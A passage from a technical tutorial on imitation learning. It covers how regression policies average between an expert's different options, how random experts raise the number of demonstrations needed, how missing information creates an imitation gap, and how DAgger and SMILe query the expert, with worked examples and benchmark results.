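The middle term is zero, because the average of $a$ is $m(o)$. The last term is the variance of the expert's actions, which the policy cannot change. The loss is therefore lowest when $\pi(o) = m(o)$. This holds at every observation, so a network flexible enough to output $m(o)$ everywhere will minimise the loss by doing so.

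The proof makes no assumption about how the expert's actions are distributed. Bishop (1994) used it in *Mixture Density Networks* to begin a critique of ordinary regression. More data make the average training loss a better estimate of the expected loss, and a larger network can approximate $m(o)$ more closely. Both bring the policy closer to the mean action, even when that action is a bad one.

The loss does not reveal the problem either, because its minimum is the variance of the expert's actions. A driver whose steering varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1 produces the same minimum loss as a driver who steers −1 or +1 equally often. Bishop pointed out that least squares cannot distinguish a bell curve from any other distribution with the same mean and variance.

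### An obstacle in the road

Suppose that a vehicle must choose one steering value to get past an obstacle. Any value from −0.5 to 0.5 hits it. The expert steers −1 in half of the demonstrations and +1 in the other half, and the observation is the same every time. If the policy outputs $x$, its expected squared error is

$$\tfrac12(x-1)^2 + \tfrac12(x+1)^2 = x^2 + 1 .$$

The loss is lowest at $x = 0$, where it equals 1 and the policy always crashes. A policy that always steers +1 would never crash and would match the expert's action half the time, but its loss is 2. If we chose between the two policies by their loss on held-out demonstrations, we would select the one that crashes.

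Absolute error, another common choice, gives

$$\tfrac12\lvert x-1\rvert + \tfrac12\lvert x+1\rvert = 1 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ between } -1 \text{ and } 1 .$$

Steering into the obstacle is now exactly as good as steering round it, so the outcome depends on accidents of training.

A policy that outputs a single Gaussian and is trained on log loss fits a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. About 38% of its samples fall between −0.5 and 0.5. The curve spreads across the gap because log loss heavily penalises giving low probability to something the expert did, and has no separate penalty for actions the expert never took. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) describes the same problem with a tree as the obstacle. A learner that fits the expert's behaviour with the usual Kullback–Leibler divergence often crashes into the tree, whereas one that uses the divergence in the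 reverse direction always turns left or always turns right.

The result also depends on how often the expert chooses each direction. If it steers +1 with probability $q$ and −1 otherwise, the mean action is $2q - 1$, which clears the obstacle once $q$ exceeds 0.75.

| Share of demonstrations steering +1 | Action under squared error | Action under absolute error | Crash rate of a sampled Gaussian |
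|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 (crash) | any value from −1 to 1 | 38% |
| 60% | 0.2 (crash) | 1 | 38% |
| 75% | 0.5 (edge of obstacle) | 1 | 38% |
| 80% | 0.6 (clear) | 1 | 37% |
| 90% | 0.8 (clear) | 1 | 29% |

With an 80/20 split, the regression policy steers 0.6, a value no expert chose, and avoids the obstacle only because the obstacle ends at 0.5. The Gaussian policy has the same mean but crashes in more than a third of cases, so sampling from a badly shaped distribution can be worse than using its mean.

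Minimising absolute error picks the majority's choice in this table whenever there is one, but this depends on having one steering value and two options. When an action consists of several numbers, minimising absolute error takes the median of each one separately. Suppose a robot arm can get round an object by moving one unit right, forward or up, and the expert does each a third of the time. In each direction, two thirds of the recorded movements are zero, so every median is zero and the arm stays where it is.

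A classifier avoids the problem. It is a network trained with log loss to predict which of nine steering values, spaced 0.25 apart from −1 to 1, the expert chose. Each training label is a list of nine numbers, with a 1 for the expert's choice and 0 for the rest. The network still learns an average, but the average of these lists is 0.5 for −1, 0.5 for +1 and 0 for everything between them. Bishop showed that for classification the conditional mean is the probability of each class, which is the information needed for a good decision. The policy never hits the obstacle, whether it samples from these probabilities or takes the largest.

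Limiting steering to nine values makes it less precise, because the values between them can't be chosen. The number of combinations also grows quickly as controls are added. Nine values for each joint of a seven-joint arm make almost 4.8 million possible actions.

A policy that keeps the options apart can still switch between them. *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that switches between going left and going right and runs into the obstacle. Human demonstrators avoid this because their current action depends on what they have already done. A policy that sees only the present observation may be unable to copy that behavior.

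### When averaging is harmless

When the expert's actions vary because of motor noise, a policy that outputs the average action can even outperform the expert. Suppose a driver's steering varies symmetrically around the ideal angle with variance $\sigma^2$, and error is measured as the squared distance from that angle. The driver's expected error is then $\sigma^2$ at each step, while a policy that outputs the mean has zero error.

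More generally, averaging does no harm at a given step if the cost is a convex function of the action, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points. Jensen's inequality then gives

$$c\big(s, m(s)\big) \le \mathbb{E}\big[c(s,a) \mid s\big],$$

so the average action costs no more than the expert's actions do on average. A similar rule applies when actions are simply good or bad. If the good actions form a convex set, everything between two good actions is also good. A throttle setting anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5 might be fine on a given stretch of road, in which case an average of 0.3 and 0.5 is fine too.

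The obstacle splits the good steering values into two separate ranges, so the average can fall between them. With the 80/20 split, the average still falls within one of the good ranges, but nothing in the training guarantees this.

The danger of averaging the expert's actions also depends on the distance to the obstacle. A van 50 metres away can drive straight ahead for a while without harm, and a small disturbance may push it far enough to one side that the demonstrations there all steer the same way. Datres and colleagues suggest that this is one reason a policy that frequently observes and replans can end up following a single sensible route. Averaging is more dangerous when the obstacle is close, or when the policy must commit to a long sequence of actions at once.

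### The robot arm with two elbow positions

Bishop was concerned with inverse problems, in which the network has to work backwards from an effect to one of its possible causes. A small example used 1,000 points from the equation

$$x = t + 0.3\sin(2\pi t) + \text{noise}.$$

Each $t$ gives one value of $x$, apart from the noise, and a network with five hidden units learned to predict $x$ from $t$ very well. Bishop then swapped the input and output, keeping the same data and loss. Some values of $x$ correspond to three separate values of $t$, and even the best network Bishop found, with 20 hidden units and careful tuning, fitted the data badly.

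The more practical example was an arm with two links, of lengths 0.8 and 0.2, moving in a plane. The joint angles determine the hand's position, but most robot tasks start from a desired hand position and require calculating the joint angles, which is known as **inverse kinematics**. Many positions have two solutions, one with the elbow up and one with the elbow down.

In Bishop's notation, the second joint angle is $\pi$ when the arm is straight. If the elbow-up solution has an angle of $\pi - \delta$, the elbow-down solution has $\pi + \delta$, and their average is always $\pi$. Averaging the two solutions therefore straightens the arm. For example, with $\delta = 60°$ the target is at a distance of

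$$\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.2^2 + 2(0.8)(0.2)\cos 60°} \approx 0.917$$

from the base, but the straight arm reaches 1.0. It points in exactly the right direction and overshoots by 0.083.

Bishop trained networks with 5 to 30 hidden units on 1,000 random arm positions, and all performed about equally badly. The best had a root-mean-square positioning error of 0.0578, with the largest errors where both solutions were possible. A mixture density network, which outputs the weights, centres and widths of several bell curves, reduced the error to 0.0053 with two curves.

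One could also delete all the elbow-down examples to leave a single answer for each position. The network would then have no examples of the positions that the arm can reach only with the elbow down because of its joint limits.

### A sharp switch is a different problem

A regression policy can produce the same bad steering values even when the expert never varies. Suppose the obstacle may sit up to one centimetre to either side of the vehicle's path, and the expert always steers right if the obstacle is left of centre, and left otherwise. Each observation now has one correct action, so the conditional mean is the expert's action.

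The expert's action jumps from +1 to −1 at the centre, but an ordinary network's output changes continuously, so near the centre it has to pass through every value in between, including those that hit the obstacle. With $n$ demonstrations evenly spaced over the two centimetres, the gap around the centre is $2/n$ centimetres wide. If the network's output follows a straight line across the gap, the middle half of the gap leads to a crash. This half accounts for $1/(2n)$ of all cases, or 0.5% with 100 demonstrations and 0.005% with 10,000.

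More data and a network whose output can change more steeply therefore reduce this error towards zero. They don't help when the expert chooses a side at random for the same observation, and the policy still crashes every time.

*Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (Florence, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of a sharp switch separately. In its particle task, a scripted expert heads for one goal and, once close to it, switches abruptly to a second. There is only one right action at each moment. The paper compared regression with implicit policies, in which a network scores possible actions and the policy takes the best-scoring one, so its output can change abruptly. With 2,000 demonstrations, regression policies reached 95% success in spaces of up to 8 dimensions, and implicit policies did so in up to 16. A better result from a more expressive policy therefore does not by itself show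 that the expert acted in several ways.

When data is limited, a network can also fit an expert's several options by switching sharply between them. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Much Ado About Noising* that when observations have many dimensions, a dataset rarely contains two conflicting actions for nearly identical observations. If one demonstrator went left around an obstacle and another went right when it looked slightly different, a network can fit both by changing its output quickly between the two observations. The policy then goes left or right, but irrelevant details determine which.

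Pan and colleagues found signs of this in Franka Kitchen, a simulated task in which demonstrators complete several chores in different orders. Over 1,000 runs, deterministic regression policies completed the chores in about as wide a variety of orders as policies that sample their actions. If this explanation is right, collecting many more demonstrations of the same situations could make a regression policy worse, because the conflicting actions would no longer be far enough apart to fit separately.

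### Tests with known alternatives

Datres and colleagues built four navigation tasks with a known number of valid routes: one task has 2, one has 4 and two have 16 each. The policy receives one picture at the start and must output all 60 steps from it. The layout is the same in all 1,000 demonstrations of a task, so a network cannot use differences between pictures to separate the routes. A run succeeds if the path avoids the obstacles, ends near a valid endpoint and is not much shorter than the expert's.

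The regression policy failed every run on all four tasks, each time outputting a path between the valid routes. Generative policies did much better, but they succeeded in only about half of the runs with 16 routes.

The researchers then tested a real surgical robot, which had to grasp a piece of artificial bowel while avoiding a sensitive area in the middle. The robot could grasp safely on either side of this area, and the 90 demonstrations were split evenly between the two sides. With the regression policy, the robot entered the sensitive area in all 20 attempts, even though the policy replanned after every two actions. One likely reason is that the policy observed only the position of the instrument's tip and whether the gripper was open, so demonstrations of the two grasps must often have contained very similar observations.

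This regression policy was trained to minimise absolute error, so its failure is consistent with the obstacle calculation, in which absolute error does not favour either side when the demonstrations are evenly split.

The most informative comparison is with a generative policy that accidentally lost one of the two options during training and always went to the same side. It succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts. The best policy, which used both sides, succeeded in 19, but a difference of two attempts is too small to show that using both is better. Datres and colleagues conclude from the navigation tasks that a policy has to cover the expert's different options to succeed on such data. Their own robot result contradicts this, since it shows that picking one valid option and staying with it can be enough to complete a task.

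### How common the problem is

The same study also estimated the number of separate options in datasets often used to test imitation learning. For a given state, the method finds similar states in other demonstrations and the actions that followed them. It fits a statistical model to these states and actions together, to account for differences between the states, and then counts the separate peaks in the predicted actions that have at least 2.5% of the probability. On the navigation tasks, where the true numbers are 2, 4, 16 and 16, the estimates were 2.00, 4.00, 15.97 and 15.92.

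The table gives the average estimates for sequences of 10 and 30 actions, and the performance of regression and the best generative policy at the end of training. Push-T involves pushing a T-shaped block to a target, and UR3 BlockPush involves pushing two blocks. LIBERO and Meta-World are collections of simulated manipulation tasks with written instructions.

| Dataset | Estimated options, 10 actions | Estimated options, 30 actions | Regression | Best generative policy |
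|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 1.01 | 1.03 | 94% | 97% |
| Meta-World | 1.04 | 1.07 | 58% | 74% |
| Push-T (state input) | 1.07 | 1.01 | 0.72 of 1 | 0.83 of 1 |
| UR3 BlockPush | 1.14 | 1.16 | 1.99 of 2 | 1.92 of 2 |
| Franka Kitchen (state input) | 1.14 | 1.23 | 2.76 of 4 | 3.21 of 4 |
| Tissue grasping (real robot) | 1.47 | 2.27 | 0% | 95% |

The simulated datasets all have averages close to one. Regression even did best on UR3 BlockPush, although the blocks can be pushed in either order. On Meta-World, five of the six generative policies beat regression, the best by 16 percentage points. But the Meta-World data contained few separate options, so averaging may not be the main reason for the gap.

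The problem can still be present when the average is near one. If a task has 100 steps and the expert chooses between two options at just one of them, the average is 1.01 options per step, yet a wrong action at that step could ruin every run. Datres and colleagues acknowledge that the ambiguity may be concentrated at the start or at a few branching points. Regression's performance is therefore important additional evidence, because a policy that steered between two valid options at an unavoidable branching point would fail far more often than these policies did on LIBERO or UR3 BlockPush.

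Pan and colleagues compared regression with flow policies, which turn random noise into actions, on 28 benchmarks, using the same network designs for both. The flow policies were more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that required high precision. The researchers then sampled actions from trained flow policies in the situations that seemed most likely to offer several options, such as a Push-T position where going left or right is equally good. The samples formed a single cluster each time.

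They also replaced each sampled action with the average of 64 samples. If the samples had fallen into separate groups, averaging them should have caused the same failures as regression, but success fell only from 97% to 95% on Push-T, from 99% to 97% on Franka Kitchen, and from 80% to 76% on Tool-Hang. These tests measure what the flow policies learned, which may be less varied than the demonstrations, but the results agree with the low estimates from the data.

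Pan and colleagues also recorded new Tool-Hang demonstrations with a deterministic expert, a trained flow policy run without its random noise. The flow policies still beat regression, so variation in the expert's actions cannot be the whole explanation. But the gap shrank from 20 percentage points to 8. Some of the original gap may therefore have come from variation between or within the human demonstrations, although the new demonstrations could also have been easier to copy for other reasons.

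In these benchmarks, averaging between separate options seems to be uncommon and rarely determines whether a policy works. It did so only on tasks that researchers had designed to have several balanced options. Both studies relied mainly on simulation and shared several datasets, so they are weaker evidence about large collections of real robot data. Such collections come from many operators with different habits, which probably adds options, but their scenes also vary more, so conflicting actions may occur less often in similar scenes.

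## What a random expert costs a learner that can represent randomness

A random expert can be much harder to learn from than a deterministic one, even when the policy class contains the expert's exact policy, randomness included, and the learner never averages actions. The per-step error $\varepsilon$ does little to explain why, because it stays large even when the learner's policy matches the expert's.

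Suppose an expert tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between two equally good actions. Any policy that picks one of these two actions, whether it is a perfect copy that tosses its own coin or a policy that always picks the same action, disagrees with the expert's sampled action half the time, so $\varepsilon = 1/2$. With $T = 100$, the quadratic bound allows an extra cost of $T^2\varepsilon = 5{,}000$, although the largest possible cost is 100 and the actual extra cost is zero. Comparing whole runs, which removed a factor of $T$ for deterministic experts, doesn't help either, because a perfect copy matches all 100 of the expert's coin tosses with probability only $2^{-100}$.

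When the odds are uneven, the 0-1 loss is misleading as well as uninformative. If the expert goes left 60% of the time, a perfect copy disagrees with it in $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 48\%$ of cases, while a policy that always goes left disagrees in only 40%. The minimum log loss is also above zero (about 0.69 for a fair coin), but the policy that achieves it is the perfect copy.

One could compare action probabilities instead of sampled actions. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* includes a bound of this kind, again about $T^2\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event. Estimated probabilities converge slowly. With $T = 100$ and the typical error of 0.05 after 100 observations, the bound is $100^2 \times 0.05 = 500$, still above the maximum cost.

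### The variance that matters

The useful question is how much the expert's random choices affect the cost. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected cost from now on if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the expert makes every later decision. Let $V(s)$ be the average of $Q(s,a)$ over the expert's own choice of action. (Both also depend on the time step, which the notation leaves out.) Foster and colleagues define the variance of the expert as

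$$\sigma^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\big(Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\big)^2\right].$$

Each term measures how much the expert's choice at one step changes the expected cost. If an expert demonstrating for a robot grasps a cup by the handle or the rim at random, and both grasps lead to the same expected cost, then $Q(s,a) = V(s)$ for both and the term is zero. The term is also zero for a deterministic expert. Randomness in the environment, such as a gust of wind, affects the term only if it changes how much the expert's choices affect the expected cost.

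With $L = \ln(100\,|\Pi|)$, Foster and colleagues' guarantee for behaviour cloning with log loss has the form

$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\lesssim\; \sigma\sqrt{\frac{L}{n}} \;+\; \frac{T L \log n}{n}$$

with probability at least 99%, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $\lesssim$ leaves out constant factors. If $\sigma = 0$, only the second term remains, and this matches the bound for deterministic experts up to the factor $\log n$. So an expert who chooses at random among equally good actions costs the learner almost nothing extra.

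To derive the first term, let $\Delta$ be the sum of $Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$ over a run, which measures how lucky or unlucky the choices of action were. When the expert acts, $\Delta$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. When the learner acts, its mean equals the performance gap. If the two distributions over runs are a Hellinger distance $D$ apart, and $\Delta$ has a mean square of about $\sigma^2$ under both, the means can differ by at most about $\sigma D$. Log loss keeps $D^2$ below $2L/n$, which gives the square root in the first term. Most of the proof goes into bounding $\Delta$ when the learner acts, because the learner may choose actions that the expert rarely would.

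The square root is there because the same error gives a different Hellinger distance for a deterministic expert than for a random one. Suppose the learner's probability of going left is wrong by a small amount $d$. If the expert always goes left, the squared distance is about $d$. If the expert tosses a fair coin, it is about $d^2$. An error of one percentage point therefore gives a squared distance of 0.01 for the deterministic expert and 0.0001 for the random one, and it takes about 100 times as many demonstrations to detect the error when the expert is random.

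The same rate appears in an example with a single junction. Suppose the left road costs 0 at every step, the right road costs 1, and the expert tosses a fair coin to choose between them. Then $\sigma = T/2$. A learner that counts turns in $n$ demonstrations misjudges the probability by about $1/(2\sqrt n)$, so its expected cost differs from the expert's by about $T/(2\sqrt n)$, which is $\sigma/\sqrt n$. If the expert instead tosses the coin at every step to choose between actions that cost 0 and 1, and the choice doesn't affect later steps, then $\sigma$ is only $\sqrt T/2$, which for $T = 100$ is 5 instead of 50.

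### How many demonstrations this takes

The table converts these rates into numbers of demonstrations, counting an extra cost of 1% of $T$ as a 1% error. It assumes a million policies (so $L \approx 18$), sets the unknown constants to 1 and ignores $\log n$. The figures for random experts are therefore only orders of magnitude.

| Expert, with $T = 100$ | For 1% error | For 0.1% error |
|---|---|---|
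| Deterministic, or random among equally good actions | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Random, with $\sigma$ about $\sqrt T$ | 5,000 | 200,000 |
| Random, with $\sigma$ comparable to $T$ | 200,000 | 20 million |

Making the learner ten times as precise takes ten times the data when the expert's random choices are harmless, and a hundred times the data when those choices can decide the whole run.

The middle row is probably closer to most practical tasks, because one action rarely determines everything that follows. If no single action can change the expected remaining cost by more than a fixed amount $\tilde\mu$ once the expert takes over, then $\sigma^2 \le \tilde\mu^2 T$. A driver who brakes a little late and then drives normally has a small $\tilde\mu$.

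Foster and colleagues also proved that the square-root term is unavoidable. For any $\sigma^2$ between $T$ and $T^2$, they constructed a task with three states, two actions and two candidate policies. On this task, every algorithm has at least a one-in-eight chance of doing worse than the expert by an amount proportional to $\sigma/\sqrt n$. Since there are only two candidate policies, the difficulty does not come from a large policy class.

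To see why, suppose the expert at the junction goes left with probability either $0.5 + d$ or $0.5 - d$. Finding out which takes the learner on the order of $1/d^2$ observations. The learner can't just always take the lower-cost road, because it never sees the costs. If it goes left half the time instead, its total cost is $Td$ higher than the expert's whenever the expert favours the lower-cost road. Consulting the expert during training doesn't help either, because each answer is another random sample from the same distribution.

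This result is supported more by proof than by experiment. Foster and colleagues ran tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, but their experts always took their mean or most likely action, so the tests don't show how the error grows when the expert is random.

### An earlier result with a faster rate

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* had already covered random experts in the tabular setting, where the learner keeps a separate record for each state. If $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states, the *expected* extra cost of copying the recorded action frequencies is at most on the order of

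$$\frac{|\mathcal S|\,T^2\log n}{n},$$

and no algorithm can improve on $|\mathcal S|\,T^2/n$ in the worst case. This is a $1/n$ rate for a random expert, which seems to contradict the $1/\sqrt n$ lower bound.

The tabular bound concerns the gap averaged over many datasets, while Foster and colleagues' lower bound concerns the gap from a single dataset. At the junction, the recorded frequency of left turns is too high about as often as it is too low. If we averaged over many learners, each trained on its own demonstrations, those that did better than the expert would cancel those that did worse, and the average gap would be zero. The remaining error in the tabular bound comes from states that the demonstrations never visited. But a single policy trained on one dataset is typically off by about $T/(2\sqrt n)$ in one direction or the other. Foster and colleagues think the faster average rate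 is special to the tabular setting and unlikely to hold for general policy classes.

### Recovering the best action behind the noise

All of these bounds compare the learner with the expert as it behaves, including its slips. Someone who records a tired operator may instead want a policy that does what the operator was trying to do. If the operator presses the right button more often than any other, the learner then only has to find the most likely action, not the exact probabilities.

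Identifying the expert's most likely action can be much easier than estimating its probability. If the expert chooses the right action with probability 0.6 and there is only one alternative, the estimated probability is still typically off by 2.5 percentage points after 400 observations, but the chance that the wrong action appears more often is below 1 in 10,000. The important quantity is the **margin**, the difference in probability between the expert's most likely and second most likely actions, which is 0.2 in this example.

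Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues showed in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) that, for this target, consulting the expert can make an exponential difference. Their example is a binary tree in which the agent goes left or right $T$ times. One leaf gives a reward with probability 3/4, and every other leaf gives one with probability 1/2. At each node on the path to the better leaf, the expert picks the correct branch with probability 3/4.

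Taking the expert's most likely action at each node leads to the good leaf, but with $T = 50$ the expert itself gets there in only about one run in 1.8 million. A fixed set of recordings therefore contains almost no information about the lower part of the path. A learner that can query the expert could collect about 70 answers at the first node, follow the majority, and repeat this at each later node. With about 3,500 answers in total, it would find the whole path with a probability of over 99%.

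This is consistent with Foster and colleagues' result that consulting a random expert cannot help in the worst case. In the tree, the noisy expert and its clone both earn an expected reward of almost exactly 0.5. The clone therefore succeeds when judged against the expert's own performance, but not against the policy that always takes the expert's most likely action, which earns 0.75.

Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm also tries to ask as few questions as possible. At each state, it considers all the models of the expert that fit the earlier answers about as well as the current one does. If they could plausibly disagree about the most likely action, it asks the expert. Otherwise it acts on its own prediction. If the margin is at least $m$ at every state the noise-free policy visits, then the total extra cost over $K$ training episodes is at most on the order of

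$$\frac{T^2 \ln|\mathcal F|}{m^2},$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the set of candidate models for each step. The total does not grow with $K$, so the average per episode falls as $1/K$, even though the expert is random. The margin condition does not cover the states that the learner visits by mistake. This matters for driving, where a person may be sure of the right action on an ordinary road and much less sure in the emergencies that a poor policy causes.

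The exact algorithm is impractical for neural networks because it must search all the models that still fit the data. Sekhari and colleagues tested an approximation on Cartpole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. With one expert, it used far fewer queries than DAgger but learned more slowly. That expert was perfectly reliable wherever a good policy would take the cart, so this comparison involved little noise. The tests with two, three and five experts are more relevant because each expert was reliable on only one part of the track and acted at random elsewhere. In those tests, the approximation, which queries selectively, did better than a learner that used the same number of queries but queried at every step.

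A learner that takes the most likely action treats the expert's variation as a mistake. If an expert grasps a cup equally often by the handle and the rim, the margin between them is zero and the guarantee is vacuous, even though either grasp would work.

### Randomness that comes from missing information

Sometimes an expert looks random only because the learner sees less than the expert does. Suppose a prize worth 1 lies behind one of two doors. The expert knows which door and opens it. The learner doesn't know, but it could look through a window first, which reduces its reward by 0.1. Looking and then opening the right door earns 0.9.

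The demonstrations show the expert opening the left door half the time and the right door the other half. A clone trained with log loss reproduces these frequencies exactly and earns 0.5. It never looks before opening a door, because the expert never needed to. The better policy looks first, so it gives zero probability to the expert's action of opening a door immediately, and its log loss is infinite. More demonstrations cannot help. The bounds above don't apply, because no policy that the learner can represent reproduces the link between the expert's choice and the location of the prize.

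Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between such an expert's policy and the learner's the **imitation gap**. They proved that a sufficiently flexible learner trained with log loss ends up with

$$\hat\pi(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi^*(a \mid s) \mid o\right],$$

the average of the expert's action probabilities over all the states that could lie behind the observation $o$. Regression averages the actions themselves and would walk into the wall between the doors. This learner averages probabilities, so it always chooses a real door, but no better than by chance.

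Their Poisoned Doors task has a similar structure. One door pays 1 but opens only with a code that the agent has to find by trial and error. The other doors are unlocked. One of them pays 2 and the rest pay −2, and only the expert knows which is which. The expert goes straight to the door that pays 2. A clone picks at random among the unlocked doors, and with four doors in total it earns −2/3 on average.

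In the experiment, methods that only imitated scored −0.59. Reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards by trial and error, scored 0, the reward for never finding the code. Combinations of the two scored −0.17. Starting from imitation hurts here because the agent first has to unlearn opening the unlocked doors. Weihs and colleagues' method scored 1. It trains an extra policy purely by imitation, using only what the learner can see. The learner imitates the expert where this extra policy reproduces the expert's action well, and relies mostly on rewards elsewhere. The method therefore needs a reward signal, unlike pure imitation learning.

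Weihs and colleagues also found that the best-informed expert is not always the best teacher. They trained learners with a limited field of view to find a goal in one corner of a grid, using experts that saw different distances. Learners did almost as well as possible when the expert saw exactly as far as they did, and much worse when it saw even slightly further. But the largest differences in sight did not always give the worst results.

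This suggests changing the expert instead of the learner. Weihs and colleagues mention work by Warrington and colleagues that trains the two together, so that the expert adapts to what the learner can see. In the two-door case, this should lead to an expert who looks through the window. Joint training isn't possible when the expert is a person or a finished program. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) addresses the more basic question of whether imitation is possible at all when expert and learner observe different variables. It gives an algorithm for deciding this and finding a suitable policy. One of its examples is a driver who hears car horns that are missing from purely visual recordings.

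### Why memory can make cloning worse

An obvious remedy is to let the learner remember what has happened so far and infer the missing information from it. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a game with five levers. One lever is correct throughout an episode, and the expert knows which one and usually pulls it. After each pull, the expert and the learner both see a signal indicating whether the lever was correct, but the signal is sometimes wrong. A learner that tries different levers and remembers the signals can eventually identify the correct one.

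At some noise settings, the clone picked a lever at random and then kept pulling it regardless of the signals. Even after 2,000 steps, it was right only one time in five. Learners that correctly treated their earlier actions as their own choices matched the expert whenever the signal carried any information.

The clone goes wrong because it treats its own past actions as if the expert had chosen them. Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 95% of the time and the signal is right 60% of the time. The clone pulls its first lever at random, and the signal indicates that the lever is wrong. The lever's chance of being correct should fall from 20% to 14%. But in the demonstrations, a pull by the expert is strong evidence that the lever is correct, and a clone that applies this inference to its own pull puts the chance at 93%. It therefore pulls the same lever again and counts that pull as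 further evidence.

Swamy and colleagues found a similar effect in two simulated running tasks in which only the expert had the target speed from the start. Giving the clone the last five steps of history lowered its average performance, while DAgger had no such sharp drop. They ran each method only four times, but engineers have reported the same problem in driving policies that repeat their last steering or braking action.

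Training on the learner's own actions solves the lever game because every pull produces a signal, so the learner gets the information it needs without seeking it out. In the two-door game, the learner gets the information only if it chooses to look. An expert who already knows where the prize is will always say which door to open, and never advise looking, however often the learner asks.

### When randomness has to be copied

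If the task has a fixed cost function and the learner observes the full state, some deterministic policy does at least as well as a random expert. In each state, this policy takes the expert's action with the lowest $Q(s,a)$. The learner usually can't find this policy because it doesn't observe the costs. It has to copy the expert's probabilities only because it can't identify the expert's good actions.

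When all the options are equally good, the learner can pick one and stay with it, like the surgical robot that always grasped on the same side.

Foster and colleagues give a more surprising case, in which the learner can ignore the randomness if it can consult the expert. In their two-step task, the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, and a simple second action can correct whatever the learner did at the first step. Learning from recordings alone takes a number of demonstrations that grows with the complexity of the pattern, because the recordings only show how to continue from the expert's own first actions. DAgger needs only a handful of episodes, because it can do the first step badly and query the expert on how to recover. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that the example is contrived, but real tasks may well contain elaborate habits that don't affect the result.

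In games, the bounds treat the opponent as a fixed part of the environment, so they don't limit the learner's losses once the opponent adapts. An expert who plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability breaks even on average against anyone. A copy that always plays rock also breaks even on average against an opponent who plays at random, so in recordings of such games the expert's choices have no effect on the expected result and $\sigma = 0$. But an opponent who notices the pattern will beat this copy every time. Even a copy that plays rock 40% of the time and the other two 30% each loses an average of 0.1 points per round to an opponent who always plays paper.

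Simulating people also requires the whole distribution. Suppose engineers test a self-driving car in simulated traffic, and 5% of real drivers brake late. If the simulated drivers always did the most common thing, none would brake late, and the car would never face the situation the test is for. Estimating that 5% to within about one percentage point takes roughly 475 independent observations, and halving the error takes four times as many. The model's purpose here is to copy the randomness accurately, even if a typical driver would score better on any measure of driving skill.

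## DAgger: what querying the expert repairs and what it leaves

The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound for behaviour cloning is weak because the demonstrations contain nothing about the states a learner reaches after a mistake. A direct remedy is to run the learned policy and ask the expert what to do in the states it visits. DAgger, the best-known method of this kind, is designed to reduce compounding error, and it does much less about averaging or the difficulty of learning from a random expert.

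### From many policies to one

Ross and Bagnell proposed two earlier methods along these lines. In **forward training**, the learner trains a separate policy for each step of the task. It learns the first policy from the expert's demonstrations, runs it for one step, asks the expert what to do in the resulting states, and trains the second policy on the answers. The third policy learns from the states that the first two produce, and so on. Each policy therefore trains on the states it will face when it is used, which removes the covariate shift. But the method needs $T$ policies, trained one after another, and the learner can't complete the task until the last one is trained. One minute of driving in Kieto's simulator would require 1,200 policies.

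The other method, **SMILe** (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning), works with a random mixture of policies. At first the mixture $\pi_0$ is just the expert. Iteration $n$ trains a new policy $\hat\pi_n$ to copy the expert in the states that the current mixture reaches, then shifts some probability from the expert to the new policy:

$$\pi_n = \pi_{n-1} + \alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}(\hat\pi_n - \pi_0).$$

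At every step of a run, the mixture picks one of its members at random to choose the action. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the expert still makes 12% of the decisions after 20 iterations. SMILe then drops the expert and scales up the other weights. The first policy, a plain clone, gets a weight of 11%, and the newest gets only 1.5%. In theory, for the extra cost to grow near-linearly in $T$, SMILe needs on the order of $T^2\log T$ iterations, or about 46,000 for $T = 100$ if the unknown constant is 1.

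SEARN, a method that Hal Daumé and colleagues published in 2009 for labelling sequences, also builds a mixture but updates the weights differently.

Ross and colleagues objected that some policies in such a mixture are worse than others and that the resulting controller may be unstable. They wanted a single deterministic policy for the whole task.

SMILe's randomness is in the learner, and it comes from the training history. Even if the expert always steers the same way at the same spot, a SMILe policy may steer differently from one moment to the next, because a different member of the mixture selects the action. DAgger removes this randomness, but it does not remove variation in the expert's own actions.

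### The algorithm

DAgger needs an expert $\pi^*$, a class of policies $\Pi$ and an ordinary supervised learning method. It works as follows.

1. Start with an empty dataset $D$ and any policy $\hat\pi_1$ from $\Pi$.
2. In round $i$, form the mixed policy $\pi_i = \beta_i\pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$. At each step, the expert acts with probability $\beta_i$ and the learner acts otherwise.
3. Run $\pi_i$ for one or more runs of $T$ steps.
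4. Ask the expert for the right action in every state of those runs, including those where the learner acted.
5. Add the new pairs of states and expert actions to $D$, and keep all the old ones.
6. Train $\hat\pi_{i+1}$ on the whole of $D$.
7. After $N$ rounds, return the policy that did best in validation.

Usually $\beta_1 = 1$, so the first round is plain behaviour cloning. In the simplest version, $\beta_i$ is zero from then on and the learner makes every decision. $\beta_i$ can also shrink gradually, as in $\beta_i = 0.5^{\,i-1}$. This can save labels, because the first few policies are poor and may mostly visit states that a better policy would never reach.

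The theory requires only that the average of the $\beta_i$ tends to zero. Even rare help from the expert changes which states the learner sees. If $\beta_i = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the expert acts at least once in 63% of runs, so most of the data comes from runs in which the learner had help.

### From single mistakes to the cost of a run

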